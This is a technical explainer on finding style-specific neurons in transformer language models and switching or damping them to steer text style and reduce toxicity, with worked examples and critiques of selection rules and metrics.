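# Steering Language Models Through Style-Specific Neurons, and Its Use in Detoxification

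## Background: style, detoxification and the neurons of a language model

Style-specific neurons are units inside a language model that respond more strongly to text in one style than to text in the opposite style. Once researchers have located these neurons, they can silence, shift or rescale them while the model generates text to move the output towards a chosen style, or away from toxic language, without retraining it. The technique combines text style transfer, an established task in language processing, with interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a neural network compute.

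Text style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) gives the example of changing the informal "Sorry about that." to the formal "I apologize for the inconvenience caused." Here informal is the source style, the style of the input, and formal is the target style, the style wanted in the output. The paper's experiments test transfer in both directions between six pairs of styles, making twelve tasks. The pairs cover formality (informal and formal), toxicity (toxic and neutral), politeness (impolite and polite), politics (Democratic and Republican), authorship (Shakespeare and modern English) and sentiment (negative and positive).

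Some of these fit the definition better than others. A rewrite can make a rude request polite without changing what is being requested. But one of Lai and colleagues' negative-to-positive examples turns a complaint that a slice was dry and tasted weird into a statement that it was moist and tasted good, which is a different claim about the food. For sentiment, and probably for politics too, "keeping the meaning" can only mean keeping the subject.

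### Two tasks called detoxification

Detoxification by rewriting turns a toxic sentence into a neutral one with the same meaning, so it is style transfer from toxic to neutral. The sentences in the toxicity pair above come from *ParaDetox*, a dataset by Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022). They took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Wikipedia comments, Reddit and Twitter, and paid crowd workers to rewrite them. Other workers then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still offensive. That left 20,437 paraphrases of 12,610 sentences. In a typical pair, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes "so why would anyone believe this person?"

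Workers could also decline to rewrite a sentence if little would be left without the insult, as in "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" Logacheva and colleagues kept such cases out of the dataset. A 2025 competition in 15 languages had a similar restriction. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), its rules defined toxicity as obscene or offensive words in a sentence that still had meaningful neutral content. Results on this task therefore concern rude wording around a usable message, and are little evidence about messages that are hostile in substance. Even on this narrower task, automatic systems in the competition remained far from the human baseline, according to *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

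Continuation detoxification aims instead to make a model less likely to produce toxic text when it continues a prompt. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They sampled 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and kept the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model continues every prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective API, a commercial classifier, then estimates the probability that each continuation is toxic. Gehman and colleagues report the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that share was 88% for toxic prompts and 48% for non-toxic ones.

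A good result on continuation does not establish a good result on rewriting, or the reverse. A continuation has no source sentence whose meaning it must keep, so a model isn't penalized for drifting to a blander subject, which would ruin a rewrite. The rewriting test always supplies a toxic sentence and an instruction to clean it up, so it doesn't measure how often the model turns toxic after a harmless opening. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) draws the general distinction that open-ended generation under a style constraint only has to match the style, while style transfer must also preserve the content.

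### From a running state to the next word

Most current language models are transformers that generate text one token at a time. For each token so far, the model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, that every layer updates. This report calls that vector the running state. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's state separately. Each step adds its result to the running state rather than replacing it.

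After the last layer, the model compares the state $x$ at the final position with a stored vector $e_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary. The dot product $e_w \cdot x$ is the word's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(e_{w'} \cdot x)}$$

The decoding procedure picks a word from this distribution and appends it to the text, and then the model runs again on the longer text. Every layer adds its contribution to the same sum, so changing one contribution changes the final scores.

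### One feed-forward layer, step by step

Neurons, in the sense that matters here, live in the feed-forward network. Many current models use a gated version, SwiGLU, one of several designs that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed. *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) calls it the common choice in modern transformers. Each neuron $i$ has three vectors that stay fixed after training: a gate vector $g_i$, an "up" vector $u_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. When a state $x$ arrives, the layer computes

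$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. This function leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. (Real models also normalise $x$ first, which the formula leaves out.) The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and a neuron is one coordinate of the list $a_1, a_2, \dots$ The output vector is the same for every text. What varies from token to token is how much of it the layer adds. Older models such as GPT-2 have a plain version without the factor $u_i \cdot x$, and the sum over output vectors works the same way.

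A toy layer with three neurons illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the text so far is "They have one" and the running state has only two numbers, $x = (1, 1)$. The vocabulary has three words, with vectors "kid" $(1, 0)$, "child" $(0, 1)$ and "dog" $(0, 0.5)$.

| Neuron | $g_i$ | $u_i$ | $v_i$ | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)$ | $u_i \cdot x$ | Activation $a_i$ | Added to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
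| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.762 | 1 | 1.762 | (1.762, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.731 | 2 | 1.462 | (0, 0.731) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | −0.269 | 1 | −0.269 | (0, 0.269) |

The three contributions sum to (1.762, 1.000), so the new state is (2.762, 2.000). If this is the last layer, "kid" scores 2.762, "child" 2.000 and "dog" 1.000. Neuron 1's output vector points the same way as the vector for "kid", so it is this layer's informal neuron. An editor who wants formal text can deactivate it (set its activation to zero) or damp it (multiply its activation by a factor between 0 and 1).

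| Edit to neuron 1 | Activation | "kid" | "child" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.762 | 61.0% | 28.5% | 10.5% |
| Damping by 0.5 | 0.881 | 39.4% | 44.3% | 16.3% |
| Deactivation | 0 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |

The general rule follows from a derivation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). Before the softmax divides by the total, a neuron multiplies the weight of each word by $\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$. Changing the activation from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ therefore multiplies that weight by $\exp((a_i' - a_i)\, e_w \cdot v_i)$. Deactivating the neuron multiplies the weight of "kid" by $\exp(-1.762)$, or about 0.17, and leaves the weights of the other two words unchanged.

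The probability of "child" rose only because that of "kid" fell, and the probability of "dog" rose in the same proportion, from 10.5% to 21.2%. Deactivation removes a push towards the source style without adding one towards the target style or towards words that fit the sentence, which is reason enough to expect problems with fluency.

Neuron 3's output vector points away from "child", but its activation is negative, so the neuron raises "child". Setting the activation to zero would lower the word. The formula gives only the direct effect of an edit, because in a full model the later layers also receive an altered state and their activations change in response. A full model also has many more neurons. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 352,000 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta, and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter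 version.

Papers define neurons and active neurons differently. Tang and colleagues call a neuron activated when the gate part, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)$, exceeds zero, regardless of the sign of $u_i \cdot x$. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) define neurons more broadly as the outputs of all linear layers outside the attention blocks, and measure them before the nonlinearity.

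Some evidence suggests that single output vectors carry recognisable content. Geva and colleagues showed graduate students the 30 words that each output vector in a sample favours most. In GPT-2, the students could tie 37% of those words to a concept, such as drinks or relative pronouns, against 16% for random vectors. Most of the words were still unexplained, and some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For some years these problems pushed researchers towards sparse autoencoder features, the units of a second network trained to split a model's activations into sparse parts. Opinion has since moved partly back towards neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found feed-forward neurons to be as sparse a basis as those features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable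 Basis*, found that most neurons in a recent Qwen model have a single role or one that clearly dominates.

### Steering and the three scores

Editing activations during generation is a form of steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) distinguishes steering from the more familiar methods of fine-tuning and prompting by what each one changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. In the toy layer, fine-tuning would alter the vectors $g_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$, a prompt such as "write formally" would alter the state $x$ that reaches the layer, and steering overwrites $a_1$. Some steering methods edit neurons, while others add a steering vector, a single direction, to the model's internal state.

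Steering is less distinct from changing the weights than this suggests, because Suau and colleagues point out that someone editing a model can build a constant damping factor permanently into its weights, without any training. Activation steering also often does worse than prompting, which takes almost no effort to try, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) note in *Steer Like the LLM*.

Style transfer has three customary scores, which the overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) sets out:

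- Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style. Lai and colleagues use a separate, publicly available classifier for each of their six pairs.
- Content preservation measures how close the output's meaning is to the input's. Lai and colleagues turn both sentences into vectors with LaBSE, a sentence-embedding model, and take the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction.
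- Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and researchers read a lower value as more fluent. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 100 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

None of these scores directly measures what its name suggests. The apology pair at the start gets a cosine of only 0.447, although most people would accept the second sentence as a formal version of the first. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that a content score has to take the intended style shift into account. Perplexity also refers to two different measurements. Lai and colleagues use GPT-2 to score the sentences that the edited model produced, while Suau and colleagues use the edited model to score a fixed set of Wikipedia text, which tests whether the edit damaged the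 model in general. A one-point rise in one measurement is therefore not comparable to a one-point rise in the other.

### From the sentiment neuron to style-specific neurons

The idea of controlling text through a single unit goes back at least to Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal state and found that one unit carried most of the information about sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together.

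The second experiment is the one relevant to steering. Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, and got positive or negative reviews to match, though the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence. This "sentiment neuron" was a unit in a recurrent network, not a feed-forward neuron in the sense above. A recurrent network is an older design that carries one state forward through the text, so holding the unit fixed affected every later step.

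Researchers at Apple applied the approach to transformers. An early version, *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), artificially activated the top 50 "expert units" for football in the largest GPT-2 model it analysed, which produced text full of football. In a fuller account, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021), Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff described a concept by a set of sentences that contain it and a set that do not. They ranked units by how well each unit's response distinguished the two sets, then fixed the top units during generation at their average value on sentences with the concept. As few as three units could be enough to induce the concept in a model with 345 million parameters.

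Fixing too many units, however, degraded the text. With 60 units fixed for the concept "bird", a story that began "Once upon a time" included an invasion of house sparrows. With 200 fixed, it ended by repeating the word "bird" over and over. Those 200 were 0.048% of the 414,720 units under study. The model has fewer than half that many feed-forward neurons, so the study must have included other kinds of unit as well. Suau and colleagues explained the collapse as a trade-off in which each further unit strengthens the concept, but past some point the model no longer produces plausible sentences.

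These experiments induced a concept in the generated text, but removing one proved harder. According to the later *Whispering Experts* paper by Suau and colleagues, the earlier work had mentioned, without measurements, that setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept.

Geva and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by strengthening output vectors in GPT-2 that make words such as "safe" and "thank" more likely. They found these vectors by hand in under five minutes and held the activations of ten of them at 3, a fairly high value. On 1,225 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The choice of vectors mattered a great deal. When they selected ten using an automatic toxicity rating of the words each vector promotes, the share fell only to 52.7%.

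The style work most directly follows a study of languages by Tang and colleagues. They ran text in seven languages through LLaMA-2 and other models and picked out the neurons, about 1% of the total, that were active mainly for one or two of the languages. They set the neurons for one language to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, deactivating the Chinese neurons lowered the grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46. Deactivating random neurons lowered it only to 4.18, which is good evidence that the larger drop came from losing neurons specific to Chinese and not merely from removing parts of the network. They also showed that activating one language's neurons and deactivating another's could change the language of the reply.

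The separation between related languages was imperfect. Deactivating the Spanish neurons lowered the score of French answers from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as deactivating the French neurons themselves (2.50). Findings also differ on where the neurons are. Tang and colleagues found them mostly in the first and last layers, whereas *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found them concentrated in the later layers of Llama-3.1, peaking at layers 27 and 28.

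Later in 2024, Lai and colleagues applied the method to styles instead of languages, in what they describe as the first use of style-specific neurons for style transfer. When prompted to rewrite a sentence, Llama-3 tended to copy much of the input and leave its style unchanged. They hoped that deactivating the source-style neurons would make target-style words more likely. Styles are harder to separate than languages because a polite request and a rude one can share almost every word, whereas Chinese and French differ in script and in nearly all their vocabulary. A rule that separates languages well may therefore pick nearly the same neurons for both styles.

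## Finding the neurons tied to a style

Researchers find style neurons by running labelled texts in both styles through a model and recording how each neuron responds. LLaMA-3 8B, the model used in most of the style experiments, has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. A selection rule has to pick out a set small enough to edit without badly degrading the model.

### The entropy rule and the overlap problem

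Tang and colleagues built their rule for languages on how often a neuron is active and ignored how strongly. For neuron $i$ and language $k$, let $p_i^k$ be the share of tokens at which the neuron's gate activation exceeds zero. Dividing these shares by their sum gives a probability distribution over languages, and the entropy of that distribution is the neuron's score:

$$\tilde p_i^k = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_{k'} p_i^{k'}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_k \tilde p_i^k \log \tilde p_i^k$$

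The entropy is low if one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity, and highest if every language activates it equally often. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then count each of these neurons as specific to every language for which $p_i^k$ exceeds a threshold, the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. The threshold was 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) gives 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B and warns that the method depends heavily on its thresholds.

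With only two styles, the rule can assign the same neuron to both. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of formal tokens and 57% of informal ones. Its entropy is 0.6928, and the maximum for two styles is 0.6931, so it hardly distinguishes them. But the rule always keeps 1% of neurons, so it will keep this one if the rest are even less selective. Both of the neuron's probabilities exceed 0.554, so it counts as both formal and informal. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages likewise counts as specific to each of them.

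When Lai and colleagues applied the rule to styles, nearly 95% of the neurons selected for Democratic and Republican text overlapped. Tang and colleagues had found an overlap of about 25% between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters. (Lai and colleagues mistakenly cite that figure as the overlap between Chinese and English.) Since a probability can't exceed 1, a neuron that clears a threshold of 0.554 for both parties is at most about 1.8 times as likely to activate on one party's text as on the other's. The 95% overlap therefore suggests that even the model's most selective neurons, by this measure, barely separate the two parties' texts.

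The measure may be the problem, because it uses only the sign of the activation. A neuron that sits near 0.5 on formal text and near 2 on informal text is always active, so its entropy is at the maximum. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the whole distribution of activation values, negative ones included. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are a neuron's distributions on two classes of text, their overlap is

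$$O = \int \min\big(f_A(v), f_B(v)\big)\,dv$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for fully separate ones. The paper tested this on seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages on the other languages. On Wikipedia text, the damage to the target language was 4.9 times as large per neuron as with the entropy rule. The entropy rule's English neurons had no measurable effect at all. Two styles of English are likely to have similar activation frequencies, so I would expect the choice of measure to matter at least as much there, though the experiment covered only languages.

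### Taking the strongest neurons and subtracting

Lai and colleagues instead ranked neurons by the size of their activations and removed the overlap explicitly. They first cleaned each corpus, dropping duplicates and sentences longer than 120 characters, and ran the two styles, $A$ and $B$, through the model separately. For each style they kept the neurons with positive activation, sorted them from highest to lowest and took the top $k$, which gives two lists, $S'_A$ and $S'_B$. The style-specific neurons are those on one list only:

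$$N_A = S'_A \setminus S'_B, \qquad N_B = S'_B \setminus S'_A$$

They tried values of $k$ from 500 to 10,000 in steps of 500 and chose among them using validation data. The largest value is only about 2% of the neurons in LLaMA-3 8B. They don't specify how they combined a neuron's activations across tokens, so the example below, with six neurons and $k = 3$, assumes a mean for each style.

| Neuron | Mean on formal text | Mean on informal text | In formal top 3 | In informal top 3 | Result |
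|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | yes | yes | removed as overlap |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | yes | no | formal-only |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | yes | yes | removed as overlap |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | no | yes | informal-only |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.5 | no | no | not selected |
| 6 | 0.9 | −0.1 | no | no | not selected |

The subtraction works well on neurons 1 and 3, which are strongly active on everything, but the rule misses neuron 5. The gap between neuron 5's two means is 1.7, almost as large as neuron 4's 1.8, but its activations are too small to reach the top three. The rule compares positions in two rankings without computing the difference between the styles, so it favours neurons with high activations.

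Raising $k$ can remove neurons from the result as well as add them. With $k = 5$, the formal list is 1, 2, 3, 6 and 4, and the informal list is 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2. Neurons 2 and 4, which have the largest gaps, now appear on both lists and drop out, leaving neuron 6 as formal-only and neuron 5 as informal-only. A similar problem occurs at the cut-off. With $k = 5{,}000$, a neuron that ranks 5,000th on one style and 5,001st on the other counts as style-specific, although the difference could easily be noise.

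Because both lists have the same length, the subtraction also leaves the same number of neurons for each style, though a model may have more neurons for one style than for the other. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English but between about 5,000 and 6,200 for each of the other six languages.

A class of text may also have few useful neurons of its own. In the 2026 work on activation distributions, editing the neurons specific to Chinese raised the model's loss on Chinese text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) by only 0.01, while editing the neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese raised it by 1.24. If two styles are related in the same way, subtraction will still return a list of neurons, but they may have very little effect.

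### Whether removing the overlap helped

Lai and colleagues tested the subtraction by deactivating source-style neurons with and without the overlap. The scores are style accuracy percentages.

| Transfer | Overlap kept | Overlap removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 74.00 | 79.40 | +5.40 |
| Formal to informal | 12.20 | 13.63 | +1.43 |
| Toxic to neutral | 47.57 | 49.78 | +2.21 |
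| Neutral to toxic | 28.44 | 29.82 | +1.38 |
| Democratic to Republican | 40.90 | 37.51 | −3.39 |
| Republican to Democratic | 44.80 | 49.70 | +4.90 |
| Impolite to polite | 77.10 | 80.10 | +3.00 |
| Polite to impolite | 18.20 | 21.73 | +3.53 |
| Shakespeare to modern | 55.80 | 63.00 | +7.20 |
| Modern to Shakespeare | 44.60 | 45.42 | +0.82 |
| Positive to negative | 78.90 | 79.75 | +0.85 |
| Negative to positive | 48.00 | 51.70 | +3.70 |

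Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve directions, and by 2.6 points on average. The one fall was in politics, which does not fit the explanation well, because that pair had the 95% overlap and should have gained the most.

A bigger problem is that the comparison seems to change both the overlap and the method of choosing neurons, since the "overlap kept" score in all twelve rows is identical to the score that Lai and colleagues report elsewhere for the entropy rule. A cleaner test would deactivate all of $S'_A$, then only $S'_A \setminus S'_B$, with the same $k$.

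The scores also vary between experiments. A separate ablation in the same paper appears to use the same configuration as the "overlap removed" column, but its toxic-to-neutral score is 52.63 rather than 49.78. That difference is larger than the 2.21 gained by removing the overlap. For Shakespeare to modern, the two scores are 68.39 and 63.00.

This suggests to me that the complete rule of Lai and colleagues usually finds better neurons for the purpose than the entropy rule does, though it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the subtraction. A poor choice of neurons can make the model less accurate than leaving it unedited, as happened in seven of the twelve directions when the entropy rule's neurons were switched off.

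### Two more rules from multilingual research

Lai and colleagues used two other language methods as baselines. The first comes from Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, who studied translation models in which an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. They mark a neuron as active on a sentence if it exceeds zero at any token, and count the sentences on which this happens. Call the count $c_i$. In each layer they then add neurons to a set $S$, most frequent first, until the set covers 95% of the layer's total:

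$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i \ \ge\ 0.95 \sum_i c_i$$

This method doesn't compare languages with one another, so a neuron that is active on every sentence in every language ends up in every set. That suited Tan and colleagues, who wanted to see how much languages share before training partly separate sub-networks for them. They found that related languages shared more, and that Maltese overlapped with the Romance languages from which it has borrowed words. But the method doesn't suit a search for neurons that belong to one style.

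Lai and colleagues also seem unlikely to have used the rule as published, although they report keeping the original settings. Setting to zero the neurons that account for 95% of a layer's activity would remove most of the layer, yet the text from this baseline was nearly as fluent as the unedited model's, so they presumably selected far fewer neurons.

The second baseline, from *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024), tests how well each neuron detects a target language. It averages a neuron's output over the tokens of each text and uses that average to predict whether the text is in the language. It scores the prediction by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the texts with the highest outputs are mostly in the target language. Using 500 texts in each of six languages, it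 keeps the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest.

The low scorers are neurons that respond less to the target language than to the others. Kojima and colleagues fixed the selected neurons of a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model at their typical values for the target language and let the model write freely. Fixing only the high scorers produced the target language in 55.0% of texts, averaged over the six languages. Fixing only the low scorers produced it in 59.5%, and fixing both produced it in 92.7%. A rule that selects only neurons with strong positive activation, as Lai and colleagues' does, misses the low scorers.

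The selected neurons overlapped by less than 5% between any two languages, but the overlap can't be expected to be that low for a pair of styles. With only two classes, a neuron that scores near the top for formal text scores near the bottom for informal text. Taking both ends of the ranking would select almost the same 2,000 neurons for both styles, so anyone adapting the rule has to keep only the top end.

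Lai and colleagues say that this method finds neurons that are active on source-style sentences but not on target-style ones, and that it needs parallel data (pairs of sentences with the same content). The original calculation, however, needs only a language label for each text.

### Scoring each neuron as a toxicity classifier

Suau and colleagues use a close relative of this method for detoxification. They take 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and record each neuron's highest response to any token in each comment. The neuron's score is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting half:

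$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i = P(z_i^{\text{toxic}} > z_i^{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(z_i^{\text{toxic}} = z_i^{\text{other}})$$

Suppose a neuron's values are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 on three toxic comments and 1.0 and 0.2 on two non-toxic ones. The toxic comment has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one 0.5, whatever share of the comments is toxic. The average precision of a useless neuron depends on that share, and would be about 0.2 on this dataset because a fifth of the comments are toxic.

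AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so a neuron with small or mostly negative responses can score as well as one with large responses. This avoids the problem with neuron 5 in the table above. AUROC can still miss a neuron whose values are either very high or very low on toxic text and in between on other text. The distribution overlap would detect such a neuron. Using the highest response also tends to give longer comments higher values, since each neuron has more chances to reach one. If the toxic comments in the sample were longer on average, many neurons would seem better at separating toxic text from other text than they are.

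Suau and colleagues treat every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 as an expert, a cut-off so low that sampling noise alone would put about half of all useless neurons above it. Their method can tolerate this because it edits each neuron in proportion to its score, but the same list would be a poor choice for deactivation.

### Activation difference times gradient

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Activation Modulation for Text Style Transfer*, do compute the difference between the styles directly. They start from source sentences and target sentences with the same content, so that the content should cancel out. For each unit $j$ they add up its values $h_{j,t}$ over the positions $t$ of a sentence, subtract the source total from the target total, and multiply the difference by a gradient term:

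$$a_j = \sum_t h_{j,t}, \qquad \Delta a_j = a_j^{\text{target}} - a_j^{\text{source}}, \qquad G_j = \sum_\theta |\nabla_\theta a_j|$$

$$\mathrm{ASI}_j = |\Delta a_j\, G_j|$$

Here $\theta$ runs over the model's parameters, and ASI stands for activation sensitivity index. The top 10% of units become the style neurons.

Both factors have problems as written. Because $a_j$ is a sum, it grows with the length of the sentence. A unit with a constant value of 0.5 totals 5 over ten tokens and 7 over fourteen, a difference unrelated to style. Formal rewrites are often longer than their informal originals, as in the apology example at the start. The gradient term measures how sensitive the unit's activation is to changes in the model's weights. Estimating how much the unit affects the output would require the gradient of some output score with respect to $a_j$.

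Kong and colleagues also looked for units sensitive to content by having the model rephrase sentences while keeping their style. About a quarter of the style units were sensitive to content too. If the content set also contains a tenth of all units, chance alone would give an overlap of 10%, so style units seem more likely than other units to be sensitive to content. Because of this overlap, editing the style units can easily change the meaning as well.

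### What counts as a neuron

The "style neurons" in Kong and colleagues' study are almost certainly coordinates of the running state, where the contributions of every earlier layer add up, rather than feed-forward neurons. The study's top 10% comes to 409 neurons. That matches a tenth of the 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA-3 8B's running state, whereas a tenth of the 14,336 neurons in one of its feed-forward layers would be 1,433. Kong and colleagues also define their activations as hidden states and report studying only the last layer.

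The other papers also count neurons differently. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons. Suau and colleagues use a broader definition that gives 835,584 units, the outputs of three matrices in each feed-forward layer. Two of those matrices produce the gate and "up" parts of a neuron, so each neuron counts twice. The third produces the layer's update to the running state, so each of its units combines the effects of all the neurons in the layer. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 neurons, which matches the total number of outputs from all linear layers in the model's blocks, including attention. Editing "1% of neurons" can therefore mean changing very different amounts of the same network.

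It is less clear which activation Lai and colleagues measured. Their formula describes a plain feed-forward layer, but LLaMA-3 has gated layers, where "activation" could mean either the gate part alone or the product of the gate and "up" parts. The gate part never falls below about −0.28, while the product can be large in either direction, so discarding negative values loses much more information with the product. In the 2026 comparison on languages, rules based on activation frequency were much less effective when the researchers used the product instead of the gate.

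### Where the style neurons are

Lai and colleagues found style neurons concentrated in the last few layers of LLaMA-3, especially the final one. When they counted these neurons for formality and toxicity, the largest count in any one layer was several hundred for informal text and fewer than a hundred for toxic text. They used this concentration in the last layers to choose which layers their decoding method would use.

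Language neurons instead cluster at both ends of the network. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. Kojima and colleagues also found language neurons in the first and last few layers. A plausible reason for the difference is that the early layers process scripts and word forms, which two styles of English mostly share.

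The selection rule alone could also cause the selected neurons to be concentrated in the last layers. Lai and colleagues appear to rank raw activations from all layers in a single list. If activations are generally larger in the last layers, those layers will supply most of the candidates for any two sets of texts. One could measure this effect by randomly splitting the formal corpus in half and running the rule on the two halves.

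Their second piece of evidence is weaker. For one sentence, they measured how far each layer's next-word predictions were from the final layer's. They describe the distance as nearly constant up to layer 26, but for some tokens it changes considerably. For one token, it falls from 4.01 × 10⁻⁵ at layer 15 to 2.59 × 10⁻⁵ at layer 26. In any case, predictions should approach the final ones towards the end of the network whatever the style of the text.

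*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) also places style in the later layers, but not at the very end. It measured how well single neurons in a GPT-2 model separate two kinds of prose, using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Neurons in layers 0 to 15 showed little separation, and the neuron that separated them best was in layer 18, five layers before the last.

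Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 (83%) differed significantly between the two kinds of prose, so statistical significance is of little use for selecting neurons. The typical effect size was only about 0.1, at which two normal distributions overlap by 96%. The strongest neuron had an effect size of 1.4, at which they would still overlap by 48%.

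## Switching off source-style neurons and repairing the decoding

Lai and colleagues' method, sNeuron-TST, lists the neurons for each style, excluding any that the styles share, and then changes the model's behaviour in two steps. The first sets the source-style neurons to zero while the model writes. This made the text less fluent, so the second step changes how the model picks each word.

### Deactivating the source-style neurons

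The prompt gives LLaMA-3 8B a sentence and asks it to transfer the sentence to the target style, keep the meaning and return only the result. Lai and colleagues set the activation of every source-only neuron to zero, in every layer, during each pass through the network. They presumably do this while the model reads the prompt as well as while it writes, so the edit may also affect how the model processes the original sentence. They list deactivating neurons in all layers as a limitation, because earlier multilingual work found that the effect of deactivation depends on the layer.

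To see what the neurons do, they compared four conditions on formality and politeness. Each cell gives style accuracy in per cent, then perplexity.

| Neurons set to zero | Informal to formal | Formal to informal | Impolite to polite | Polite to impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.00 / 92.53 | 11.20 / 87.69 | 79.50 / 105.35 | 14.80 / 92.34 |
| Source style | 80.53 / 104.17 | 13.63 / 96.83 | 80.06 / 127.26 | 19.37 / 105.12 |
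| Target style | 76.25 / 113.14 | 8.51 / 106.23 | 65.50 / 136.10 | 9.27 / 112.51 |
| Both | 78.42 / 108.22 | 9.27 / 100.79 | 73.48 / 131.22 | 10.36 / 108.64 |

Deactivating the source-style neurons raised accuracy in all four directions, but only the polite-to-impolite gain, from 14.80 to 19.37, is clearly larger than chance variation. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points on the formality test set (500 sentences) and 0.9 on the politeness set (2,000), so the two gains of about half a point could easily be noise. In the paper's overlap experiment, what seems to be the same edit scores 21.73 on polite-to-impolite, 2.4 points higher than here.

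Deactivating the target-style neurons had a larger effect. Impolite-to-polite accuracy fell by 14 points, and polite-to-impolite accuracy fell from 14.80 to 9.27. This suggests that the target-style neurons help produce the target style, although part of the drop could come from general damage to the model, since perplexity was highest in this condition.

### Why the text becomes less fluent

Perplexity rose every time Lai and colleagues deactivated neurons, by 10% to 21% when they deactivated the source-style neurons. It rose in both directions of each style pair, so the increase can't be explained by one style having higher perplexity under GPT-2 than the other.

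Lai and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming too likely to use words of the remaining style, which it strings together whether or not they fit. In their example, the edited model turns the positive sentence "Both dishes were prepared with quality veggies" into "Neither dishes were prepared with poor veggies". The result is ungrammatical, and its two negative words cancel out, so it barely reads as negative.

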